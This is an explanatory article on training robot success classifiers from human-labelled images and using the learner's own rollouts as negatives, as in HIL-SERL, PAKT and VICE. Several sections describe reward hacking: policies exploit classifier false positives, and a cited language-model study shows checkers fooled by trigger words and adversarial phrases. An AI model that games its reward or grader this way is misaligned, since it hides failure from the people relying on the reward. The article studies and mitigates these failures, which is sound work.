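# Learning robot rewards from human-labelled success images, with the learner's own rollouts as negatives

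## What a success classifier does in robot reinforcement learning

A success classifier estimates the probability that a robot has finished its task, usually from one or more camera images. Engineers train it on pictures that people have marked as "done" or "not done", then use its output as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the robot learns by trial and error. This means they don't have to write a program that recognises a finished task, which is difficult for many household and factory jobs. The method dates from the 2010s, and several real-robot systems published in 2026 still use it in nearly its simplest form.

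### Reinforcement learning with a mug and a coaster

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a real robot arm the task of pushing a mug across a table onto a coaster, with the mug starting in a different place each time.

The *state* of the world includes the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the mug and coaster. The robot has access to the state only through observations, which here are camera images and perhaps joint-sensor readings. Much of the theory assumes that an observation reveals the whole state, but a single camera can break that assumption, since from a low angle a mug in front of the coaster may look like a mug on it. The robot takes an *action*, such as moving its gripper a centimetre to the left. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. After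 each action comes a *reward*, a number that in the simplest scheme is 1 if the mug is on the coaster and 0 if it isn't.

A *rollout* is the sequence of observations and actions produced by running the policy once, from the starting position to the end of the attempt. Learning means changing the policy so that its rollouts collect more reward. Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. A policy that pushes the mug straight to the coaster therefore earns more discounted reward than one that takes a detour, even without a separate reward for speed.

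The policy changes many times during training, and algorithms differ in whether they reuse experience from its earlier versions. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from rollouts of the current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from experience gathered by any policy, so they store past steps in a *replay buffer* and reuse them. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives sample efficiency as the main advantage of off-policy algorithms, because reusing data reduces the number of interactions needed with the environment. This matters on a real arm, which makes one attempt at a time and needs a person to put the mug back between attempts. Singh and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic, and *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), a system for industrial assembly, uses an extension of it.

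"On-policy" also describes data. An on-policy sample is a state that the current policy visited. The replay buffer also holds older samples, such as a picture from an hour ago of the mug lying on its side, when the policy still knocked it over. That picture is not an on-policy sample because it came from an older policy.

### Why cameras make the reward hard to program

None of this machinery supplies the reward. In a simulator, the reward is a one-line test of whether the centre of the mug is within two centimetres of the centre of the coaster. The simulator has both positions in memory, but on a real table the exact positions are unknown. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, points out that goal tests in general need the object's pose (its position and orientation), which a physics engine reports exactly and perception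 can only estimate.

So someone has to build a perception system. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) mentions motion capture and specialised vision systems as the usual choices. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) adds thermal cameras, which earlier researchers used to track fluids. For the mug, it might be reflective stickers or a pressure sensor under the coaster. Every new task needs its own setup, and the robot can only learn where that setup is installed. Learning directly from pixels was meant to avoid a separate perception system, but computing the reward requires one again.

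For some tasks, even exact object positions would not be enough to tell whether the robot has succeeded. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a program can compute the distance to an object from poses but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. Engineers can instead reward something they can measure, but the robot may then earn the reward without completing the task. Singh and colleagues tried to teach an arm to drape a cloth over a box by basing the reward only on the gripper's distance to a target point. The gripper moved straight to the target, and the cloth did not drape.

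A person could watch the robot and assign the reward. According to Wan and colleagues, human verdicts are the labels closest to the intended task, but they take a lot of work to collect. The PAKT policy acts ten times a second, which comes to 36,000 frames in an hour of robot time. *LAMP* (2026), a method for training dexterous robot hands, needed between 20,000 and 40,000 steps of online practice for each of its four tasks. These are too many frames to label by hand, but a classifier can score all of them after a person has labelled a much smaller set.

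### How the classifier learns, and how it errs

The classifier is an image network that reduces a picture to a single number, f, followed by a function that squeezes f into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Each training image carries a label y. A *positive* example (y = 1) is one marked as success, and a *negative* (y = 0) is one marked as failure. A frame that a person has marked as showing the completed task is a *success image*. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the images:

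loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For a success image, the second term is zero and the loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.105 if the classifier gives the image 0.9, and about 2.303, some 22 times as much, if it gives the image 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to f is p − y, which is −0.1 in the first case and −0.9 in the second, so training pushes the score upward nine times as hard in the second case. A failure image scored 0.9 also has a loss of about 2.303, and training pushes its score down.

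A trained classifier can make two kinds of error in its output. A *false positive* is a failure that it scores as a success, such as a score of 0.95 when the mug is next to the coaster. A *false negative* is a real success that it gives a low score. A *false negative label*, by contrast, is an error in the training data, where a real success is marked as a failure. The loss above treats every label as correct, so training on a false negative label lowers the score of a picture in which the mug is on the coaster, along with the scores of similar pictures.

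In reinforcement learning, a classifier's false positives do more damage than its false negatives. A false negative slows learning by withholding a reward the robot earned. A false positive rewards the robot for failing, and the learning algorithm reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward. Researchers call the result *classifier exploitation*, where the policy raises its reward by reaching states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes.

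Even without any such search, false positives add up. Suppose a classifier mistakes 1% of failure frames for successes, and an attempt lasts 100 frames without the mug ever reaching the coaster. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real errors cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure will usually be lower. Still, a classifier accurate enough to sort photographs can be quite poor at assigning rewards.

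### The simplest loop

In its plainest form the method has three steps:

1. A person collects images of the task and marks which of them show success.
2. An engineer trains the classifier on the marked images.
3. The robot practises, and the classifier scores what the camera sees after each action. The score, or some function of it, is the reward.

LAMP follows this recipe closely. While collecting data, the operator marks the moments when the task is complete, and the software saves the unmarked states from those sessions as negatives. The classifier takes a front view and a wrist view. During practice, the reward is 1 when the classifier's success probability exceeds 0.90 and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the attempt. PAKT uses a similar rule with a threshold of 0.85. *WoVR+* (2026), which trains policies inside a learned simulator, uses one small classifier per task or task stage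 and keeps giving the reward after the classifier first detects success.

WoVR+ also freezes its classifiers before reinforcement learning starts. A *fixed classifier* is easy to run and reason about because it always gives the same image the same reward. But reinforcement learning doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, however often the policy triggers them.

LAMP reports that online practice raised average success over its four tasks from 56.25% to 98.75%. That is an impressive gain for a robot hand, but the same classifier, at the same threshold, provided both the training reward and the success labels in the evaluation. Any false positive that the policy had learned to produce would therefore be rewarded in training and counted as a success in the evaluation. The result is good evidence that the policy learned to produce outcomes the classifier labels as successes, but it is evidence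 that the policy learned the tasks only to the extent that those labels are accurate.

### Demonstrations, success images and preferences

Marking success images is one of several ways for a person to tell a robot what to do.

A *demonstration* shows how to do the task. The person steers the arm through the whole motion while the robot records observations and actions together. Demonstrations are rich in information, but producing them takes equipment and skill. LAMP's operators controlled the fingers with a glove and the arm with a six-axis mouse, and recorded 20 to 50 demonstrations per task. Johannsmeier and Narang note that such devices often need operator training or dedicated hardware. Guiding the arm by hand is more natural, but the person may move it at speeds or accelerations that the policy can't reproduce, which their system is largely designed to prevent.

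A success image shows the result but not how to reach it. Fu and colleagues stress that the person supplying it need not know how to perform the task. For the mug, someone can put it on the coaster by hand, take a picture, shift things a little and take another. Singh and colleagues started their robots with about 80 such images and no demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the robot is free to find a motion that no person would have shown it, but it has to find that motion unaided. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) calls the general problem of learning from success examples alone *example-based control*. Its method drops the separate reward model and learns to predict future success directly.

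A *preference* is a person's judgement of which of several attempts is better. The person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks one, and a reward model learns to predict the picks. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find them easier than absolute scores. Comparisons can also carry information that success labels lack. If the mug stops two centimetres short of the coaster in one attempt and falls on the floor in another, both attempts are labelled "failure", but a preference records that the first was better. However, comparisons between failed attempts can't establish what counts as finished, no matter how many are collected.

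Working systems combine these inputs. LAMP and PAKT both put demonstrations in the replay buffer and get their reward from a success classifier, and PAKT's operator can also correct the arm during practice. The demonstrations give the robot a start on the motion, and the classifier determines whether it worked.

### Why one goal image is not enough

A goal-conditioned reward is a standard way to specify a task with a single picture of the result. In its strict form, as Murphy defines it, the reward is 1 only when the current state equals the goal state. A softer form gives more reward the more similar the current image is to the goal image.

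A single goal image cannot show that several outcomes are acceptable. In another task from Singh and colleagues, the arm has to insert a book into any one of several empty slots in a bookshelf, but a goal image has to show the book in one particular slot, say the left one. Under the strict reward, a book placed neatly in the right-hand slot earns nothing. Under the softer one, it earns less than it should because the picture differs from the goal in the region where the book is.

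A set of success images can show that more than one outcome counts as success. If some images show the book on the left and others show it on the right, the classifier has to give both a high probability, and the easiest way to do that is to learn what they have in common. On the real robot, the arm started from random positions, and Singh reports that the trained policy put the book in different slots depending on where the book started, usually the nearest one.

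The same holds, to a lesser degree, for the mug. Its handle may point in any direction, and the arm may have withdrawn to the left or to the right. A single photograph fixes these details without showing which of them matter. Eighty photographs with the handle pointing in different directions show that its direction doesn't matter. This only works if the person varies the details that are irrelevant to success. Eighty photographs of a book in the left slot would probably teach the classifier that success means the left slot.

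### Three open choices

The simple loop leaves its designer with three questions.

Only a few arrangements count as a mug on a coaster, but there is no limit to the failures that could serve as negatives, such as the mug on its side, the mug on the floor, or the arm blocking the camera. Fu and colleagues considered it unclear how to sample negatives correctly, and their method, VICE, uses the states that the policy visits.

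To turn the classifier's output into a reward, LAMP and PAKT cut the probability off at a threshold, while Singh and colleagues used its logarithm. These choices give the robot different guidance on the way to the coaster. Fu and colleagues doubted whether rewarding a classifier's output produces the intended behaviour at all.

The classifier saves work only if a person doesn't have to label every frame. If it needs just 80 photographs and a person to answer an occasional question, that person could set up a new task in an afternoon.

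## Collecting labelled images and training the first classifier

A person can collect the images for a success classifier in about five minutes, according to *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2025). The paper presents HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms on real hardware while a person watches and sometimes takes over. The robots learned to insert memory cards into a motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf and thread a timing belt over two pulleys, and a classifier supplied the reward in every task but one. Johannsmeier and Narang later used the same reward method in PAKT.

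### Recording and labelling

The person steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a six-axis mouse, while the software saves camera frames. When the task is complete, the person presses a button, and the software marks those frames as successes. Every other frame counts as a failure. A typical data set has 200 success frames and 1,000 failure frames, which Luo and colleagues equate to about ten attempts of ten seconds each.

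The person would push the mug around the table, past the coaster, halfway onto it and finally all the way on, holding the button while the mug is fully on the coaster. This is much quicker than sorting photographs, because one press labels a whole stretch of video.

Labelling this way is fast, but frames from one stretch are nearly identical, so 200 positives from ten attempts may show only ten different placements of the mug. Slow reactions also produce false negative labels. At ten frames a second, pressing half a second late labels five frames of a finished task as failures.

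The classifier starts from ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-10 turns each camera image into a list of numerical features, and a two-layer network on top, called the *head*, turns those features into the score f. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss for 100 iterations. So little training on so few images can work because the pretrained network already responds to edges, textures and shapes, and the head only has to learn which of these distinguish a finished task from an unfinished one.

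### Choosing cameras

Wrist cameras move with the arm and give a close view of whatever the gripper holds. Where their view doesn't show enough of the scene, Luo and colleagues add side cameras. They crop each image to the relevant area and shrink it to 128 × 128 pixels.

Cropping matters at that resolution. If the image covers 64 cm of table, each pixel covers 5 mm, so a mug that overhangs the coaster by 5 mm differs from a well-placed one by about a pixel. If the crop covers 16 cm, the same overhang is four pixels wide.

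The classifier and the policy don't have to use the same views. In the USB task, the policy received images from two wrist cameras and a side camera, while the classifier used only the side camera. HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough*, a guide to running the code, suggests a separate camera for the classifier, or several zoomed-in crops from one camera, when success is hard to see. Luo and colleagues list these settings and accuracies, among others:

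| Task | Classifier's cameras | Classifier accuracy | Longest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card (RAM) insertion | two wrist | 97% | 100 steps |
| Solid-state drive assembly | two wrist, one side | 95% | 100 steps |
| USB pick-up and insertion | one side | 96% | 120 steps |
| Car dashboard assembly | two wrist, one side | 98% | 200 steps |
| Handover between two arms | one side | 99% | 200 steps |
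| Timing belt assembly | two side | 96% | 200 steps |
| Flipping an object in a pan | one wrist | 97% | 100 steps |

### What to vary between images

Details irrelevant to success should vary in both the success and failure images. Suppose the person always withdraws the arm before pressing the button, and the arm is near the mug in every failure image. A classifier could then separate the two classes perfectly by checking whether the arm is withdrawn, and the robot could earn its reward by moving the arm aside. The remedy is to record some failures with the arm withdrawn and the mug next to the coaster.

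Object positions and grasps need the same treatment. During practice on HIL-SERL's memory card task, the arm started anywhere within a range of 4 cm and 6 degrees, and the operator periodically put the card down and picked it up again so that it sat differently in the gripper. The classifier's images should cover at least that much variation, because the classifier will have to score it. In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021) taught a simulated humanoid robot to grab and lift a cube. They recorded ten sessions, each with 200 successes and 440 failures, and changed the position of the robot's arm between sessions to provide this kind of variation.

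Lighting is harder to control. Johannsmeier and Narang fixed the exposure of their cameras, but daylight still changes over the day. *RoHIL* (2026) tests policies trained with HIL-SERL and similar methods at eleven levels of lighting change, with different spotlights and light from windows. A reward classifier that uses the same cameras faces the same problem. If it was trained on images taken in the morning, it may assign different rewards to the same behaviour in the afternoon.

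### Near-misses as failures

The classifier learns little from an easy failure, such as a mug at the far end of the table. The slope of the loss is p − y, where p is the classifier's score and y is the label, which is 0 for a failure. A failure that scores 0.01 therefore has a slope of 0.01, while a near-miss that scores 0.9 has a slope ninety times as large and lowers the score more strongly. For this reason, the person should spend most of the recording time close to success.

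For the memory card, the HIL-SERL guide suggests trying to insert it in the wrong place, inserting it only halfway, and holding it right next to the slot. Johannsmeier and Narang also recorded cards that sat unevenly. They say these examples reduced false positives during practice. This is plausible, but they did not train a classifier without them for comparison.

The person labelling near-misses must also decide where success begins. In the peg-insertion example for WSRL, another robot reinforcement learning method, anything from a half-inserted to a fully inserted peg counts as a success. HIL-SERL's guide lists half-inserted memory cards as failures. A classifier can learn either rule, but the resulting policies may differ. If an attempt ends at the first reward, a robot trained under the looser rule gets no extra reward for pushing the peg the rest of the way.

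Failures usually outnumber successes in these data sets because there are more ways to fail. The HIL-SERL paper's typical counts give five negatives per positive, the guide recommends two or three, and PAKT used two. This ratio affects the classifier's scores. If the images carried no information, the classifier would minimise its loss by scoring every image at the share of positives in the data, which is 0.33 at two negatives per positive and 0.17 at five. The ratio also changes the scores of informative images. An image that scores 0.85 at two negatives per positive would score about 0.69 at five, if the extra failures were of the same kind. A threshold copied from another system can therefore be stricter or looser than it was there.

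### Testing on separate recordings

The test set should consist of whole recordings kept out of training. Accuracy on the training images is a poor measure, since a network can memorise them. Randomly held-out frames aren't much better, because each will probably have a near-duplicate in the training set, recorded a tenth of a second earlier. Mouliets and colleagues trained on eight of their sessions, used one for validation and tested on the last, where their classifiers averaged 98% accuracy. They attribute the high figure to the simplicity of the simulation.

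*GroundedDream* (2026), a method that trains policies inside a learned simulator, used 80 attempts by the initial policy for each real-robot task: 50 to train the classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. Choosing the threshold on the test recordings would make the classifier look better than it is, so it is worth setting aside a separate 15. Because the recordings show the policy's own attempts, the test includes failures the robot actually makes, which may differ from those a person would think to stage.

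Overall accuracy, the usual summary, doesn't show how often a classifier rewards failures, which matters most. In a set of 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a classifier that rejects everything is 83% accurate. One that is 95% accurate makes 60 errors, which could all be missed successes, so that it misses 30% of successes and never rewards a failure, or all false positives, so that it catches every success but also rewards 6% of failure frames. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a study of failed robot attempts that had been recorded as successes, therefore uses the share of failed attempts that a detector catches, rather than overall accuracy.

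*GroundedDream* shows how much the two measures can differ. Its classifier judged 468 of 500 simulated attempts correctly (93.6% accuracy). It missed only 8 of 276 successes (3%), but accepted 24 of 224 failures (11%), which would have earned a reward.

Small test sets cannot rule out error rates like these. If a classifier makes no false positives on n independent failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% per frame takes around 3,000 independent failure frames with no false positives. That is as many negatives as PAKT's entire data set for one task, and frames from the same recording are far from independent.

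### From frame errors to false successes

Before starting reinforcement learning, it is worth working out how many of the rewards will be real. Let q be the false-positive rate per frame and T the number of frames in an attempt. If errors are independent, the share of failed attempts that earn at least one reward is

F = 1 − (1 − q)^T

With q = 1% and T = 100, F is 63%, as calculated earlier. Now suppose that a share s of all attempts truly succeed, and that the classifier detects every one. The share of rewarded attempts that are real successes is

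R = s / (s + (1 − s)F)

Early in training, the success rate s might be 5%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail, and about 602 of the failures earn a reward. Only 50 of the 652 rewarded attempts, or 8%, are real successes. Reducing the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, cuts rewarded failures to about 90 and raises the share of real successes to 36%. Longer attempts increase the number of rewarded failures. At 200 frames and a 1% false-positive rate, 87% of failed attempts earn a reward.

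However, real errors tend to come in runs. Suppose each run lasts ten frames, or one second at PAKT's rate of ten actions a second. A 100-frame attempt then has about ten separate chances for a false positive instead of 100.

| False positives per frame | Pattern of errors | Failed attempts that earn a reward | Rewarded attempts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | independent | 63% | 8% |
| 1% | runs of ten frames | 10% | 36% |
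| 0.1% | independent | 10% | 36% |
| 0.1% | runs of ten frames | 1% | 84% |

Runs of errors are better on average than isolated errors, but they carry a greater risk that a policy will learn to reproduce them. A one-second run probably has a cause, such as the mug standing in front of the coaster and hiding its edge, and the policy can learn to recreate that situation. An error on a single frame may be noise that the robot can't reproduce.

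HIL-SERL's classifier for the memory card was 97% accurate, and attempts lasted up to 100 steps. By the same arithmetic, if the error rate on failure frames had been 3% and the errors independent, 95% of failed attempts would have earned a reward. Yet the final policy succeeded in all 100 test trials, so the false-positive rate during practice must have been much lower than 3%, or the errors must have been heavily clustered. One likely reason for a lower rate is that data sets full of deliberate near-misses are harder to classify than ordinary practice, where the card is often nowhere near the slot. Some of the 3% will also have been missed successes.

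A direct test avoids these assumptions. With the classifier running, the person steers the arm through 50 full-length attempts that all fail and counts how many earn a reward. That count estimates F, including any effect of correlated frames.

HIL-SERL uses a similar but less systematic check. The operator runs the classifier while recording demonstrations, watches for attempts that end without a real insertion or real insertions that earn no reward, and then records more examples of whatever went wrong. If the classifier rewards a memory card held in the air, for example, the operator adds failures with the card in the air. This check will miss some errors because good demonstrations rarely pass through the clumsy situations that an untrained policy gets into.

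### Reducing false successes

The easiest change is to raise the threshold. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, defaults to 0.5 in its version of HIL-SERL, compared with 0.85 in PAKT and 0.90 in LAMP. A higher threshold removes false positives that score lower than most real successes. However, it still accepts a misplaced mug that scores 0.97, and it makes the classifier miss more real successes. HIL-SERL's developers strongly recommend collecting more data or adding cameras before changing the threshold. That seems right, because raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed successes, while better data can reduce both.

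Another option is to require several positive frames in a row. *RIFAR* (2026) uses such a rule for attempts generated by a learned model, which predicts a value at every step. An attempt counts as a success after six consecutive values above 0.99, or after one value of at least 1.0 followed by three above 0.99. If a classifier made independent errors on 1% of frames, requiring three positive frames in a row would reduce false successes from 63% of failed attempts to about 0.01%. But if errors came in runs of ten frames, as can happen when a view is consistently misleading, the same rule would stop none of them. The rule also delays detection by a few tenths of a second, which is harmless for a mug that stays on its coaster, but it could miss a success that lasts only a moment.

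A second camera is better suited to misleading views. A mug that hides the edge of the coaster from the side won't hide it in the same way from above. Suppose each camera has its own classifier with a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. Both would then be wrong on 0.01% of frames. If a reward required both to agree, about 1% of failed 100-frame attempts would earn one, and at a 5% success rate the share of rewarded attempts that were real successes would rise from 8% to 84%. But if each classifier independently missed 5% of successes, requiring agreement would miss almost 10%. The errors also won't be independent if neither camera can see what matters, such as whether a connector is fully seated. HIL-SERL gives all the chosen views to a single classifier, which can learn to combine them but doesn't require each view to show success.

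A person is the most reliable check. HIL-SERL had a person label each attempt at the end in its only task without a classifier, knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Training took 10,000 steps at 20 steps per attempt, so the person made about 500 judgements. This added little work because a person had to reset the scene after every attempt anyway.

For longer tasks, a person could check only the attempts that the classifier marks as successes. In the example above, assuming independent errors, the person would check 652 of every 1,000 attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, and 140 at 0.1%. Human confirmation therefore works best with a classifier that is already quite good. It also does not correct missed successes, because nobody looks at the attempts that the classifier rejects.

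### Why demonstrations and corrections matter

A robot that never succeeds learns nothing from an accurate yes/no reward, because every attempt gets a reward of zero. When Luo and colleagues ran HIL-SERL without demonstrations or human corrections, its success rate was 0% on all three tasks (memory card insertion, dashboard assembly and object flipping).

Demonstrations provide the first successes. HIL-SERL normally starts with 20 to 30 of them in a separate buffer, and half of every training batch comes from that buffer. The learning algorithm uses these examples to estimate the *value* of each situation, which is the discounted reward the robot can expect from there. Value spreads backwards from the end of a successful attempt. With the discount factor of 0.97 HIL-SERL used for the memory card, a situation ten steps before success is worth about 0.74, and one fifty steps before is worth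 about 0.22. The classifier gives no reward for getting closer to success, but the value estimates eventually provide that guidance along the paths the data cover.

The robot's own mistakes soon take it off those paths to places that no demonstration visited, such as a card jammed at an angle against the slot. The person can then take over, move the arm back on course and return control. The software stores these corrections in both the demonstration buffer and the ordinary replay buffer, so the learning algorithm samples them often. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, HIL-SERL reached success rates of 48% on the memory card, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on flipping. The full system, with far fewer demonstrations, reached 100% on all three.

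How much to help the robot is a matter of judgement. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues let the robot explore for 20 to 30 steps, then move the object near its target and let the robot practise the last part. Early on, they help it finish often enough that at least a third of attempts earn a reward. But they warn that constantly using long interventions to complete the task inflates the value estimates and can make training unstable.

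This help also makes the classifier's errors less harmful. Assuming independent errors and 100 frames per attempt, raising the true success rate from 5% to a third increases the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded from 8% to 44% at a 1% false-positive rate per frame, and from 36% to 84% at 0.1%. HIL-SERL therefore shows that a simple classifier can work when a person supplies early successes and watches the robot, but it is much weaker evidence for leaving a robot alone with the same classifier.

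### Fixed and updated classifiers in 2026

PAKT, published in September 2026, keeps HIL-SERL's reward almost unchanged. Its four tasks are inserting a peg, a memory card, a fixture and a busbar (a metal bar that conducts power across a data-centre computer tray). Each task has its own classifier, a frozen ResNet-10 with a two-layer head. It is trained for 100 iterations on about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives, and then kept fixed.

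In 100 trials per trained policy, PAKT succeeded 100% of the time on the peg, 98% on the memory card, and 99% on both the fixture and the busbar. Johannsmeier and Narang's own runs of HIL-SERL reached 100%, 88%, 99% and 85%. Both systems used the same reward procedure, so the classifier can't explain the difference. PAKT changed how the arm moves and how the person guides it. The results show that a fixed classifier can support success rates near 99%, at least for insertions where the finished state looks much the same every time and the wrist cameras capture it up close. One operator did all the demonstrations and corrections, and only the memory card result averages several training runs.

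*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the software package that preceded HIL-SERL, already included the option to update the classifier. Users could learn a reward either with a classifier trained on hand-marked successes and failures or with VICE, which keeps adding states visited by the policy as negatives. The paper's experiments used the plain classifier for two tasks, routing a cable and moving an object between bins. A third task, inserting a circuit-board component, needed no classifier because the arm's position was enough to determine success. The policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

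*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) trains its reward models on hand-guided robot motions, policy rollouts, videos of people and simulation, to cover a wider range of failures than PAKT does. Each example has a label from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. People label all but the simulated examples, so a successful policy rollout can be labelled as a success.

*EvoHIL* (2026) updates its classifier while the robot practises, and each new version must pass a test on held-out data before it assigns any rewards. A frame becomes a new positive example only if a person confirms it. Unconfirmed frames are provisional negatives, even if the classifier has just rewarded them. The classifier can therefore unlearn a false positive during training, which PAKT's cannot. However, any real success that the person fails to confirm may enter the training data as a failure.

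## Using the learner's own rollouts as negatives

EvoHIL adds negatives to its classifier's training data while the robot practises. The idea goes back to VICE (Fu et al., 2018), which goes further by labelling every state the policy visits as a failure and repeatedly retraining the classifier on those labels. Some of the labels will be wrong, since a policy that is learning the task also produces successes. But the classifier gets negatives from the states where its mistakes would do harm.

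### How a policy finds false positives

Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts a mug lying on its side with its base towards the camera, and an untrained policy produces this arrangement in one frame out of 10,000. If frames were independent, a test set of 1,000 failure frames from this policy would have only about a 10% chance of including it, so the classifier would probably pass the test. But in 20,000 steps of practice, the robot will come across the arrangement about twice. Each time, it earns a reward and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely, so an error that affected 0.01% of frames before training may affect most of them afterwards.

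Classifier exploitation is hard to predict from test accuracy because the test set contains only the states that someone happened to record, while training moves the policy towards whichever states the classifier scores highest. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier avoids exploitation only if its negatives cover the entire state space, which is impossible with camera images.

However, only some false positives lead to exploitation. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, the programs or models that grade a language model's answers during training. They call a false positive exploitable if a feature of the answer triggers it and the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. In one controlled experiment they describe, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python"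 cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it earned too little extra reward. In another study, weak tests for generated programs inflated the training reward, but accuracy on separate tests didn't change and the errors didn't spread over 800 training steps.

These results come from language models, but the condition makes sense for robots too. A false positive matters only if the policy can reach a state that triggers it. A classifier that accepts an upside-down picture of the table does no harm if the camera never turns over. Accepting a mug in front of the coaster is dangerous, because the policy can push the mug there more easily than onto the coaster. The same condition may help explain why the fixed classifiers of Johannsmeier and Narang worked so well. Demonstrations and corrections kept the policy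 close to situations the operator had recorded, so it had few chances to discover unfamiliar ones.

Testing a reward model on policy rollouts, as *GroundedDream* did, can reveal some of the reachable errors before training. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested reward models this way for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that follow written instructions. The test used about 10,000 rollouts with known outcomes for each of four groups of simulated tasks. The reward models did poorly on one group, where reinforcement learning also improved the policy least. But rollouts recorded before training can't show what the policy will learn to do later.

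Repairing the classifier once is not enough either. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned language-model judges on phrases that had fooled them. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases. VICE therefore repairs the classifier repeatedly during training.

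### The VICE loop

VICE starts with a set of success examples and no labelled failures. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Label all of those states as negatives.
3. Train the classifier to separate them from the success examples, using the cross-entropy loss.
4. Update the policy using the new classifier's output as the reward, then return to step 1.

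Suppose the classifier gives a high score to images of a mug in front of the coaster. The policy learns to push the mug there, so the next batch of negatives contains many such images. Retraining lowers their score, and the policy has to reach some other state to get a high reward. If it finds another false positive, the process repeats.

The loop also produces near-misses without anyone staging them. An untrained policy mostly supplies easy negatives, such as a mug at the far end of the table. Once the policy can push the mug to within a centimetre of the coaster, its rollouts fill the training set with images of these near-misses, and the classifier has to learn to tell them from successes.

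### What the classifier learns

With enough data and a flexible enough network, it is possible to work out exactly what a classifier trained this way will output. Let p₊(s) be the density of success images at state s. If there are only a few possible states, this is simply the share of success images that show s. Let ρ(s) be the corresponding density of the policy's visits. If positives and negatives are equally numerous, the contribution of state s to the average loss is proportional to

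−p₊(s) log D(s) − ρ(s) log(1 − D(s))

where D(s) is the classifier's output. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to D(s) is zero, which means p₊(s)/D(s) = ρ(s)/(1 − D(s)). Solving for D(s) gives

D(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + ρ(s))

The odds D/(1 − D) are then p₊(s)/ρ(s), and their logarithm is

log [D(s) / (1 − D(s))] = log [p₊(s) / ρ(s)]

For an ordinary classifier, the left-hand side is the number f that the network converts to a probability. As a reward, f is positive in states that are more common among the success images than among the policy's visits, and negative in states that are less common. With k negatives for every positive, the reward drops by log k in every state, but the differences between states stay the same.

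D(s) is therefore the probability that an image came from the person's collection rather than from the policy, not the probability that the task is done.

An example with three states shows how this affects the reward. In state A, the mug is at its starting point. In state B, the mug is in front of the coaster and hides the coaster's edge, so it looks as if it is on the coaster. In state C, the mug is on the coaster. Of the success images, 90% show C, 9% look the same as B to the classifier, and 1% look like A.

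| State | Share of success images | Policy visits at the start | Reward | Policy visits after it moves to B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, starting point | 0.01 | 0.90 | −4.5 | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| B, look-alike | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.89 | −2.3 |
| C, goal | 0.90 | 0.01 | +4.5 | 0.01 | +4.5 |

At the start, moving from A to B raises the reward by 4.5, so a policy that rarely reaches C will probably learn to go to B. A fixed classifier would keep giving B a reward of 0, and the policy could settle there. VICE retrains the classifier on the new visits, which lowers the reward at B to −2.3, about the same as at A. The reward at C is still +4.5, so only C now offers an improvement, though the policy still has to find it by exploration.

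Now suppose the policy learns the task so well that it visits the states in the same proportions as the success images: 1% at A, 9% at B and 90% at C. Every ratio is then 1, so every reward is log 1, or 0. The classifier can no longer separate the two sets of images, and the reward doesn't favour any state.

Improving the policy beyond that point reverses the reward. If the policy spent 99% of its time at C and 0.5% each at A and B, the reward would fall to about −0.1 at C and rise to +2.9 at B. VICE would then push a nearly perfect policy back towards the look-alike, because the policy's successes also count as negatives and B makes up 9% of the success images.

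*Replacing Rewards with Examples* contains a related proof for its own method, which keeps collecting data with the latest policy. If the policy visits each state exactly as often as it appears in the success examples, all states appear equally successful and every policy counts as optimal. An exact match is impossible in most real tasks, because the task starts unfinished and the robot would have to spend every step in a finished state. A real policy will therefore usually keep visiting some states more often than they appear in the success images.

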